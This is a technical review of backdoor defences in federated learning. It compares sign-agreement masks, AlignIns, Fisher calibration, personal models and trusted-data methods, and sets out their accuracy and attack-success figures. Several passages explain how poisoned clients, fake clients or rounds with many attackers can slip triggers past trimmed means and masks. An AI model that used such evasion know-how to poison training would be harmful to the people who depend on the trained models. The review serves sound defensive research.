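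The defence also lowers accuracy somewhat in every training run, whether or not there is an attack. With no attacker, the invariant aggregator reached 68.5% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on Twitter, which is 3.3 and 4.0 points below plain averaging. Comparing the methods only under attack hides part of this loss. On CIFAR-10, the invariant aggregator was just 0.2 points less accurate than plain averaging in that comparison, but the attack had already lowered plain averaging's accuracy by about 4 points.

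Small differences in these results are unreliable, however. The "±" figure beside each average in Wang and colleagues' tables is a variance, according to a note. Most are 0.001, rounded up, so the standard deviation between runs could be as high as about 3 percentage points. On phishing emails, some averages combine opposite outcomes. The 66.7% for majority voting, with a variance of 0.333, is what three runs would give if the attack succeeded completely in two and failed completely in the third.

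### Why both parts were necessary

The mask and the trimmed mean together reduced attack success by more than the sum of their separate effects. On CIFAR-10, the mask alone lowered it by 6 points and the trimmed mean alone by 20, but together they lowered it by almost 72. On phishing emails, neither had any effect alone, but together they blocked the attack completely.

In the separate tests, the attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time under the trimmed mean alone, so the small steps left by the trimmed mean are unlikely to explain why the defence worked on CIFAR-10 despite its loose threshold. It is more likely that honest clients' signs were not random in the parameters that mattered, but Wang and colleagues did not report the signs for those parameters.

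The variant mentioned earlier that suppressed useful features kept the trimmed mean but replaced sign agreement with the ratio of the updates' mean to their variance. This ratio depends on the size of the updates, so the rule can block updates to a parameter that every honest client moves in the same direction but by very different amounts. Clean accuracy fell to 55.4% on CIFAR-10 and 61.3% on Twitter. Attack success was 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and 60.3% on Twitter, where it was twice the rate with sign agreement.

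The linear simulation described earlier, with one parameter per feature, is the best case for the invariant aggregator. The aggregator kept the trigger out of the model without reducing the weight on the honest feature, even though that feature was somewhat stronger on some honest clients than on others.

### Stronger attackers and more uneven data

In further tests on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues varied one condition at a time. The attack success rate was 0.1% when 15% or 20% of clients were malicious, and at most 0.3% when the attacker used a pixel pattern up to four times the original size. They did not test malicious shares above 20%.

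When the malicious clients coordinated their updates, their attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against the invariant aggregator, 27.1% against FLIP, 58.0% against FLTrust and 87.8% against the geometric median. In FLIP, honest clients reconstruct likely triggers and train the model to resist them. Clean accuracy was between 66.5% and 68.1% for all four defences. Adapting attacks to the invariant aggregator raised their success rate by no more than about 5 points on any of the three tasks.

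Wang and colleagues tested the defence under increasing label skew. As the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ fell from 1.0 to 0.5 and then 0.2, clean accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.7% and then 63.2%, while attack success never exceeded 0.1%. But they give no results for plain averaging at the same levels of skew, and plain averaging also loses accuracy when clients' data are uneven. Without those results, we can't tell how much, if any, of the 6.4-point drop the defence caused, or whether the attack was as strong at 0.2 as at 1.0.

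In a fourth setting, every client held the whole training set, and clean accuracy was 85.7%, 16 points higher than at $\alpha = 1.0$. The two settings differ both in skew and in the amount of data, since each client in the fourth setting had 100 times as many images.

The threshold is also hard to choose. Wang and colleagues start with a threshold equal to the malicious share of clients and raise it if the defence needs to be stronger. They kept it at 0.2 for CIFAR-10 but used 0.6 for the other two tasks, where the starting values would have been 0.1 and 0.2. A real server doesn't know the malicious share, and without trigger examples it can't measure whether the defence is strong enough. On CIFAR-10, at least, the defence worked with a wide range of thresholds and trim shares, and with only 10 clients picked per round.

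### Using signs to reject whole clients

A server can also use sign agreement to decide which clients to trust. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) proposes one such method, AlignIns. It removes a suspicious client's whole update, whereas the invariant aggregator removes contested parameters from every client's update.

AlignIns gives each client two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the client's update $u_i$ and the current model's parameters $w$:

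$$\omega_i = \frac{u_i \cdot w}{\|u_i\|\,\|w\|} .$$

For the second score, the server finds the majority sign for each parameter across all clients. It then takes the largest 30% of entries in a client's update by absolute value and calculates what share of them match the majority sign. If a client's three largest entries are +0.9, −0.8 and +0.5, and the majority is positive for all three parameters, the score is 2/3. The server doesn't check the client's small, noisy entries, which can swing an ordinary sign count.

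The server rejects a client if either score is more than one standard deviation above or below the median, so it also rejects clients that agree with the majority unusually often. Finally, it shrinks any remaining update longer than the median and averages the results.

One standard deviation is a strict limit. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, each test would reject 32% of clients even without an attacker, and two independent tests would together reject 53%. Still, the strict limit did not lower clean accuracy much in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

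Xu and colleagues' main experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious. The next table shows results from their supplementary material for a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5. Attack success is the average of six tests, covering three attacks at two shares of poisoned data each. The averages are calculated from the individual results, because most of the averages printed in the supplement do not match those results. Clean accuracy is the accuracy of a model trained without an attack.

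| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.1% | 60.2% | 63.3% | 98.9% |
| Plain averaging of honest clients only | 85.1% | 1.8% | 63.3% | 0.6% |
| Robust learning rate | 59.9% | 1.4% | 35.8% | 42.0% |
| Geometric median | 79.8% | 54.1% | 34.2% | 19.5% |
| FoolsGold | 86.0% | 35.8% | 62.8% | 70.2% |
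| Lockdown (each client trains a subset of parameters) | 84.1% | 5.2% | 60.9% | 16.9% |
| AlignIns | 83.8% | 1.9% | 59.2% | 0.7% |

The second row shows what a server could achieve if it identified every malicious client. AlignIns came within 0.1 points of that on both datasets, though it lost 4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Robust learning rate, Ozdayi and colleagues' rule for reversing contested updates, is the defence in this table most similar to the invariant aggregator. It stopped the attacks on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy by 25 points, compared with only 10 points when the data were i.i.d. This is consistent with the earlier concern about reversing updates where honest clients disagree. The invariant aggregator only masks these updates, so it need not lose as much accuracy.

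With i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data, the rule classified trigger images correctly about 10 points less often than AlignIns, not 49.74 points less often as Xu and colleagues write. Its six individual results average 75.3%, but their table lists the average as 35.93%, apparently by mistake, which is the same figure as for plain averaging.

### What skew does to sign checks

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues report plain averaging at several levels of skew. The attack in this test also optimised its trigger.

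| Dirichlet parameter | Plain averaging | Robust learning rate | Bulyan | AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 61.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 94.8% | 81.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| i.i.d. data | 94.2% | 86.2% | 15.6% | 2.9% |

The attack was about equally strong under plain averaging at every level of skew, so the table fairly shows how skew affected the defences. AlignIns had its worst result at the strongest skew, but attack success was still only 5.2%. Bulyan, which selects mutually close updates and then trims them, became unreliable at that level. Robust learning rate failed at every level, although it had stopped three simpler attacks on the same dataset.

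In a separate test with skew as strong as 0.1 and up to 30% of clients malicious, AlignIns also classified more trigger images correctly than robust learning rate, the geometric median and Lockdown.

When Xu and colleagues removed parts of AlignIns, they found that the sign check alone depends heavily on honest clients having similar data. With i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data, it held attack success to 2.9%. With less similar data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), attack success was 94.1% with the sign check alone, 77.6% with the cosine score alone, and 47.0% with both. It fell to 1.7% when the server also shrank long updates.

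The defence let nearly half of the attacks through without the last step, which ignores signs, and worked once that step was added. The trimmed mean plays a similar part in the invariant aggregator, so both defences needed a limit on size as well as the sign rule.

The results of the same test may vary partly by chance. When the defence checked the largest 30% of entries together with the cosine score, the attack success rate was 47.0%. The rate was 77.9% when it checked 50%, but only 61.8% when it checked 70%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the largest entries are the most informative, but if so, checking 70% should have worked less well than checking 50%.

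They also prove a bound on the squared distance between the server's result and the average honest update. The bound holds if fewer than a third of clients are malicious and the filter is not too strict, and it grows with the differences between honest clients' gradients. It stays above zero even with no malicious clients, so it cannot show how much of the error an attacker causes.

### Comparing clients with clean data on the server

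Wenke Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, also work parameter by parameter, but they compare each client with clean examples on the server instead of with other clients. For every parameter $v$ they estimate its importance on a dataset $D$ by the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability that the model gives the correct label:

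$$I_v(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, w)}{\partial w_v}\right)^{2}\right].$$

A parameter $v$ with a high $I_v(D)$ strongly affects the predictions on dataset $D$. The mismatch for $v$ between client $i$'s data $D_i$ and the server's clean data $U$ is $H_{i,v} = |I_v(D_i) - I_v(U)|$. A parameter that detects a trigger should be important on a malicious client's data and unimportant on the server's, so its mismatch should be large.

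The method uses the mismatch twice. During local training, each client adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_v H_{i,v}\,\big(w_v - w_v^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

to its loss, where $w_v^{\text{old}}$ comes from its previous local model. This discourages changes to mismatched parameters. When the server averages the clients' models, it also gives less weight to clients with a large total mismatch.

Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three or five of them malicious. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

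| Method | $\alpha = 0.5$, 30% malicious | $\alpha = 0.5$, 50% malicious | $\alpha = 1.0$, 30% malicious | $\alpha = 1.0$, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 64.2% / 70.5% | 59.7% / 87.2% | 66.9% / 69.3% | 62.2% / 86.3% |
| Robust learning rate | 64.0% / 63.0% | 61.4% / 83.9% | 67.8% / 69.6% | 62.9% / 84.4% |
| DnC (removes statistical outliers) | 60.9% / 9.7% | 51.3% / 88.8% | 62.7% / 9.2% | 57.5% / 83.8% |
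| FLTrust | 55.7% / 9.1% | 49.6% / 52.9% | 66.7% / 10.6% | 58.0% / 46.6% |
| Fisher calibration | 62.9% / 12.1% | 58.7% / 28.9% | 64.7% / 15.7% | 59.2% / 39.6% |

An attack success rate near 10% probably means the backdoor is gone. On MNIST, the lowest rates are all just above 10%, which is about the share of test images that truly show the target digit, so the rate seems to include images of the target class that the model classified correctly.

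With 30% of clients malicious, DnC and FLTrust had lower attack success than Fisher calibration at both levels of skew, and FLTrust was also more accurate at $\alpha = 1.0$. Fisher calibration had the advantage when half the clients were malicious. Methods that compare clients only with one another then have no honest majority to rely on, but the server can still use its clean data to identify which parameters matter for ordinary images.

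In both comparisons, Fisher calibration did better at 0.5 than at 1.0, which is the opposite of the usual effect of skew. But Huang and colleagues tested only two levels of skew and fixed the random seed, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Methods are ranked by the average of clean accuracy and the share of attacks that fail, so a useless model can rank high. At $\alpha = 0.5$ with half the clients malicious, a version of the trimmed mean fell to 10% accuracy. Every attack on it failed because its model never gave the target label, so it scored 55 out of 100 and came second, behind Fisher calibration at 65.

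Most of the protection on MNIST came from the penalty that clients apply to themselves. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 30% of clients malicious, attack success was 99.3% with neither part of the method, 98.5% with only the new averaging weights, and 12.0% with only the penalty. The averaging weights are too mild to exclude any client, since the client with the largest mismatch still gets more than a third of the weight given to the client with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 the two parts contributed more equally. Attack success was 29.9% with only the penalty, 51.4% with only the weights, and 12.1% with both.

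Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can refuse to apply the penalty. Their low attack success rates therefore apply to attackers that poison their data but otherwise train as instructed. The server also needs clean examples for the task, though the method performed about as well with 16 as with 512.

### One defence, very different results

The invariant aggregator is not among the six existing defences in Xu and colleagues' main comparison or the eleven in Huang and colleagues'. Tan and colleagues also left it out of their study of feature skew. These papers therefore neither confirm nor contradict Wang and colleagues' results, and combining figures from different papers into one ranking would be misleading.

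Two similar tests of robust learning rate gave very different results, so either result alone could be misleading. Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and a fixed pixel pattern in half of each malicious client's data. Attack success was 0.9% in Xu and colleagues' test and 63.0% in Huang and colleagues' test. The first test had four malicious clients out of 20 and ran for 150 rounds, while the second had three out of ten and ran for 50. The rule may also have been stricter in the first test, where it lowered clean accuracy by 25 percentage points. In the second, it lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, possibly because it reversed the updates to very few parameters.

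Xu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Wang and colleagues' conditions, with 100 clients and 20 picked per round. On skewed CIFAR-10 data, AlignIns had 79.5% clean accuracy and 1.9% attack success. Robust learning rate had 41.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% attack success, and the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time against both FoolsGold and Lockdown. The invariant aggregator had 67.7% clean accuracy and 0.1% attack success with a similar division of clients, but with a different network and trigger. A pixel pattern and a rare livery can differ in how easily a network learns them and in how much honest data contradicts them, so these results do not show whether AlignIns or the invariant aggregator is the better defence.

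The number of malicious clients that take part in each round also matters. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker that controls 20% of the clients in every round, and they suggest this is why Krum did much worse in their tests than in earlier work, where one malicious client took part every ten rounds. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) review nineteen studies of backdoors that several malicious clients plant together, and find that most report how many clients are malicious in total but not how many of them take part in each round.

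Robust learning rate appears four times among the defences listed for those nineteen studies. The invariant aggregator doesn't appear by name, although one entry says only that 15 defences were tested, without naming them. Lian and colleagues also ran 875 experiments of their own, comparing clients that each train on one piece of a trigger with the same number of clients that each train on the whole trigger. The aggregation defences they tested filtered both kinds of update about equally well.

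However, they found a weakness in how researchers measure success against split triggers. Models that had learned a trigger from separate pieces responded to the most effective single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger. None of fifteen sampled papers that used the split attack as a baseline checked whether single pieces worked. Wang and colleagues report 0.1% attack success for a split trigger on CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues report 1.1% to 1.5% for AlignIns under skew, but neither gives separate results for the pieces.

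## Can invariance tell a trigger from a rare but honest feature?

The experiments so far measured how often a defence blocked a trigger, but not how often it also blocked a useful feature that only a few honest clients have. A server may be unable to distinguish such a feature from a trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no defence can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the training data.

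### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues consider ordinary training on one pooled dataset, where some natural features already work like triggers. Pasting a tennis ball into a picture can make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, label the picture "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the training data. Adding antlers to other images makes a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to label them "deer".

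A planted feature can also look natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photos without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Anyone checking the labels would have found no mistakes, because every altered photo still showed a cat.

Suppose someone receives these photographs without knowing whether an attacker added the hats or the owners dressed up their cats. The dataset is the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only the dataset gives the same result in both and is wrong in one of them.

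Every defence therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues describe four common assumptions and how each can fail:

- Triggered examples form a separate group in the network's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small pattern. A hat does not.
- Triggered examples do not help the model with clean ones. Attacks that leave the labels correct can break this assumption.
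- Features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter are enough for good accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because many features that matter appear in only a few examples.

They propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average model output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. Its strength is the effect of one more such example:

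$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k) .$$

To illustrate this, they added a red square to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They justify the assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger. But rare honest features can be strong too. In their example, one more photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A federated server also cannot retrain models on chosen subsets of the training examples, because it does not hold them.

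### What the division into clients adds

Pooling data removes the record of how many sources a feature comes from. A thousand images with the same mark could come from one client or from 200. Keeping the data divided by client can show which, and invariance-based defences use this information. They assume that features worth learning are supported by more clients than the attacker controls. This is the last assumption in the list above, applied to clients instead of examples. It fails when a feature worth learning appears in only a few clients' data.

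In a hypothetical federation of ten honest hospitals, two have a scanner that prints a mark on each image, brighter when a built-in sensor detects calcium. The mark is a valid sign of disease. The other eight hospitals have a different scanner that doesn't print the mark. In a second hypothetical federation, eight honest hospitals never see the mark, and two malicious clients use it as a trigger for the label "disease".

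In the one-weight model with $m = 1$, the server receives two updates of +0.5 and eight of 0 from either federation. The agreement is 0.2, so a mask with a threshold of 0.6 blocks the mark in both. In both, the trimmed mean is 0 and plain averaging raises the weight by 0.1. Lowering the threshold below 0.2 would admit the valid sign and the trigger together. The federations differ in whether their labels are true, and the server would need outside evidence, such as biopsy results, to determine that.

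The cost of blocking the valid mark falls on two hospitals. Suppose every hospital's other features together work like one feature with $m = 1$ and variance 1, independent of the mark. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, accuracy at the two hospitals is

$$\Phi(1) = 84.1\% \ \text{ without the mark, and } \ \Phi(\sqrt{2}) = 92.1\% \ \text{ with it.}$$

Blocking the mark doubles the error rate there, from 7.9% to 15.9%, but average accuracy across ten equally large hospitals falls by only 1.6 percentage points.

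Average accuracy can therefore hide much of the harm. Without an attack, the defence by Xiaoyang Wang and colleagues lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points. If that whole loss fell on a fifth of the test images, accuracy on those images would be 16.5 points lower. They report no accuracy for individual clients, and their results don't show whether the loss was concentrated or spread evenly.

### Honest clients that look malicious

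Hongyi Wang and colleagues tested a similar pair of clients. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. One honest client also had 588 photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled "airplane". The attacker had photographs of Southwest planes labelled "truck" and trained on them for 50 consecutive rounds.

Krum rejected both clients' updates. This stopped the backdoor, but the shared model recognised the WOW planes poorly. With plain averaging, the model learned to recognise the WOW planes, but the backdoor also succeeded. Krum is an extreme case because it keeps only one update per round, but the experiment confirms that a defence can exclude an honest client for the same reason it excludes an attacker.

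Excluding such clients can also weaken the defence. An honest client with correctly labelled Southwest planes, for example, would counteract the trigger. Suppose the trigger has gained some weight in a federation of ten clients. Two malicious clients push the weight up, one honest client pushes it down, and seven send 0. The agreement is 0.1, so the mask leaves the weight unchanged, and the only client with evidence against the trigger can't remove it.

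Giving more influence to clients that the model serves badly helps attackers, because their false labels also produce high losses. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary averaging with a method that favours clients with high losses. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, both methods had about 91% accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of clients trained on false labels, averaging still reached 89.7%, but the other method fell to 75.1%.

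*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to screen updates when each client multiplies its update by a power of its loss. A large update may then come from an attacker or from an honest client that the model serves badly. The server cannot tell these apart by size alone, so rejecting large updates risks excluding the clients that this weighting is meant to help.

Besides affecting the model's accuracy, rejection can damage a client's reputation, lose it payments and exclude it from later projects (*Fairness in Federated Learning*, 2025). These risks are greater when the server rejects whole clients. The invariant aggregator does not label any client as malicious, but a client may then never learn that the server discarded the feature it contributed.

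### Personal models

One remedy is to let each client keep a model that differs from the shared one. In Ditto, client $i$ trains a personal model $v_i$ by minimising

$$F_i(v_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\| v_i - w \|^2 ,$$

where $w$ is the shared model. A small $\lambda$ lets the personal model follow the client's own data, while a large one keeps it close to the shared model.

This can restore part of a rare feature. If the mask has kept the valid mark's shared weight at 0, a hospital whose data contains the mark learns a personal weight of about 1.1 when $\lambda = 0.1$, or 0.34 when $\lambda = 1$. The best weight for its data is 2.

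But the same penalty can copy a backdoor into an honest hospital's model. Suppose the shared model has a weight of 2 on a trigger that never appears in the hospital's data. The hospital's loss doesn't depend on its personal model's weight for that trigger, so the penalty pulls that weight all the way to 2. The personal model then gives the hospital no protection against the kind of trigger it most needs protection from.

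Test results are consistent with this reasoning. Ditto reached 94.4% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in the attack with false labels, but Li and colleagues left backdoors to future work. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran 600 experiments with four backdoor attacks and six ways of personalising a model. Methods that share the whole model, including Ditto, gave no robustness against the backdoors.

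Two methods that share only part of the model did much better. In FedRep, one of them, clients share a feature extractor but train their own final classifiers. Attack success fell below 10%. An honest client's classifier is not trained on any examples that tie the trigger to the target label, even if the shared extractor can detect the trigger. Qin and colleagues also propose a defence for ordinary federated models that needs less computation. Each client resets its classifier after training and retrains it on its own data. This also made the attacks much less successful.

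However, Qin and colleagues assumed a weak attacker, with one malicious client that joined every tenth round and could change only its data. The attack in *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), designed for models with personal layers, remained a significant threat under the best of six defences. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) reports that existing attacks failed against personalised models on Fashion-MNIST, but it also presents a stealthier one. Personal layers can fail if, for example, a poisoned extractor represents the trigger by the same internal features as the target label, because every honest client's classifier would then output that label.

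Clients with little data can't avoid this risk by training separately without losing accuracy. On FEMNIST without an attack, separately trained models reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the shared model and 83.4% for Ditto.

### Grouping similar clients

If the server gave each group of similar clients its own model, the two hospitals with the valid mark could form a group. Within that group, their agreement would be 1, so their model could use the mark. Two malicious clients could also form a group, but the trigger would stay in a model that only they use.

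This protection depends on keeping attackers out of honest groups. If a malicious client imitated the two hospitals on ordinary images and joined their group, it would make up a third of it, compared with a tenth of the whole federation. Smaller groups protect rare features better, but each has fewer honest clients to outvote an attacker.

The idea depends on giving each group its own model. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing defences, includes Allouah and colleagues' method of averaging each update with its nearest neighbours, but the server then combines all the updates into one model. With eight updates in each average, the two updates of +0.5 become +0.125, and the eight zeros stay at 0. A trimmed mean that discards two values from each end is still 0, so the server loses the mark. No study appears to have tested whether separate group models can preserve rare features while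 keeping triggers out.

### A small trusted dataset

A server with some reliably labelled examples has outside evidence about which labels are right. In Sun and colleagues' method, the server uses 20 such examples per class to calculate how each class would change the model. It then checks whether each client's update is a non-negative combination of these changes, as it should be if the clients differ only in their mix of classes. It also checks whether the update is implausibly large.

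This method rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from the honest clients with the highest losses. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the most damaging of seven attacks was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for the next best method. But all seven attacks were designed to ruin the model, not to plant a backdoor. The theory also assumes that images of a class look alike on every honest client, which the scanner's mark violates. If the trusted images never show the mark, an update that teaches the model the mark fits the expected mixture no better than one that teaches it a trigger.

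Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, fine-tune the shared model on trusted data after aggregation. They argue that a server needs both this step and filters or robust averages, because filters and robust averages stop malicious updates that are far from the honest ones, while fine-tuning removes backdoors from updates that are close to them. Their attacks broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20. Three versions of their combined defence withstood every attack they tested, including one by an attacker that saw all honest updates before sending its own.

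These results are strong evidence that trusted data can help against backdoors, but they don't show what happens to rare honest features. The theory assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, unlike the hospitals with different scanners. In the linear model, fine-tuning on images without the mark leaves the mark's weight unchanged, whether the mark is a valid feature or a trigger. In a neural network, the same fine-tuning could damage both kinds of feature because features share parameters.

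Even a large set of trusted data can lack a rare feature. If one image in 1,000 has the feature, a random set of 200 images has an 82% chance of missing it, and a random set of 2,000 has a 14% chance. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the data could come from a trusted client, public sources or volunteers. If the trusted client is a hospital with the other scanner, none of its images will have the mark, however many it provides.

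With trusted data, a defence can work without the honest majority that counting requires. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, group clients by loss and use the server's trusted data to decide which to rely on. The method needs only the server and one client to be honest. They tested it against flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise, all of which tend to raise the loss on clean data. A backdoored model can have a low loss on clean data, so it would be harder to detect this way.

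### When most clients agree on the wrong feature

Agreement can also favour harmful features. Suppose all ten hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds, and these scanners print the word "portable" on the image. The word predicts disease at every hospital, but only because staff had already judged the patient very ill.

The table compares this word with other features under a mask with a threshold of 0.6.

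| Feature | Clients where it predicts disease | Agreement | Mask | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a tumour | 10 of 10 | 1 | Keeps it | Keep it |
| Valid scanner mark | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | Blocks it | Keep it |
| Trigger | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | Blocks it | Block it |
| The word "portable" | 10 of 10 | 1 | Keeps it | Block it |

Anyone who adds the word to a healthy patient's scan can make the model more likely to predict disease, even if no client was malicious during training. Adding more hospitals won't expose the problem if they all follow the same practice. Agreement shows that a feature predicts the label on many clients, but not that it would still do so if the practice changed.

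An attacker can also strengthen a feature that honest clients already use. Suppose eight honest hospitals' best weights for such a feature are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.4, while two malicious clients prefer 2. All clients train fully from a weight of 0. Nine updates are positive and one is 0, so the agreement is 0.9. A trimmed mean that discards two values from each end removes both malicious updates, but also the two lowest honest ones. This raises the weight to 0.9, compared with an honest average of 0.7, although trimming stops the attacker from pushing it above the highest honest value.

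*Fairis* (2026) describes a similar weakness in defences against attacks that make a model unfair. These attacks keep accuracy close to normal, so the harmful updates resemble honest ones and pass outlier checks. *Fairis* proposes weighting clients by a direct measure of fairness instead. The equivalent for backdoors would be to measure how the model responds to the trigger, which the server can't do without knowing the trigger.

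### More attackers in a round than expected

Counting has further problems even when honest clients agree on the right features. The malicious share can be higher in one round than in the whole federation. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting, 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the server picks 20 per round, and the trimmed mean discards five updates from each end. If the server picks at random, the probability that a round has more than five malicious clients is

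$$\sum_{i=6}^{20} \frac{\binom{20}{i}\binom{80}{20-i}}{\binom{100}{20}} \approx 17.3\% ,$$

or about 52 of the 300 training rounds.

Suppose that in one round, six malicious clients each send +0.50 for a parameter and 14 honest clients each send −0.03. The agreement is 0.4, so the parameter passes the threshold of 0.2 that Wang and colleagues used. Trimming leaves nine honest updates and one malicious update, which average +0.023. The parameter therefore moves towards the trigger, although 14 of the 20 clients pushed it the other way. A threshold of 0.5 would have blocked the change.

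Random selection has less effect on how often a trigger passes a strict mask. With a threshold of 0.5 and random honest signs, the probability is 10.5% for exactly four malicious clients, as given earlier, and 12.2% if their number varies at random. The rise is small because rounds with few attackers offset most of the effect of rounds with many. But in a round with more than five attackers, at least one malicious value may survive the trimming, and it can be of any size.

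Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the share of malicious clients is no larger than the share of updates trimmed from each end. They describe an attacker that controls 20% of clients "at every round", so their tests may have had no rounds that broke this condition. With their settings for tweets, such rounds would be rare even if clients were selected at random. Ten of 100 clients are malicious, and the server picks 15 clients and discards four updates from each end, so more than four of those picked would be malicious in only 0.6% of rounds.

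For CIFAR-10, discarding seven updates from each end would reduce the 17.3% to 1.8%. But this would leave only six of the 20 updates for each parameter, removing more of what unusual honest clients contribute. If all clients took part in every round, the share of malicious clients wouldn't vary, but training would require more communication.

### Fake clients

Counting clients is useful only if each client is an independent source. *FedSV* (2025) points out that an attacker can add its own devices to a federation as clients. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, each attacked round has ten honest clients and four added fake ones, so 29% are malicious.

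In a federation of 100 honest clients, an attacker needs 25 fake clients to control 20% of the total. With 50 fake clients, it controls a third. At that point, no threshold can both block a missing trigger and stop the attacker from freezing useful features. With 100 fake clients, it controls half the total.

The server cannot tell from a sign count whether several clients have the same owner, so it has to control who joins. A group of hospitals can check each new member, but this is much harder for an app on millions of phones. Raising the threshold is a poor substitute, because it also requires more honest clients to have a feature before the model can learn it.

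### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates required for sign counting. Suppose the server learns only that ten updates to a parameter add up to +0.2. Ten honest clients may each have sent +0.02, which gives an agreement of 1 in favour of the change. Or two malicious clients may each have sent +0.5 while eight honest ones each sent −0.1, in which case eight of the ten clients oppose the change.

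However, the mask depends only on the total of the signs, so clients could send their signs separately through the same protocol. The server would learn that the signs add up to +10 in the first case and −6 in the second, without seeing any client's sign. But the protocol would have to check that every entry is −1, 0 or +1. Otherwise, two malicious clients could each enter +7 and turn the total of −6 into +6. Even with this check, they could report signs that don't match their updates. Sending the signs separately also doesn't help the trimmed mean, which has to sort the individual values.

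The defences proposed by Sun, Fenaux, Kritharakis and their respective colleagues all compare or test individual clients, so the recent work described here doesn't resolve the conflict. Hongyi Wang and colleagues note that inspecting individual updates may violate privacy even in systems without secure aggregation.

Some defences don't require the server to inspect individual updates. The server can add noise to the combined model, but Hongyi Wang and colleagues found that adding more noise reduced accuracy more on Southwest planes than on ordinary images, so this defence too can harm rare inputs most. Training personal classifiers and fine-tuning on trusted data also require no inspection, because both can happen after the server has combined the updates. However, Fenaux and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone cannot remove a backdoor introduced by malicious updates that are far from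 the honest ones.
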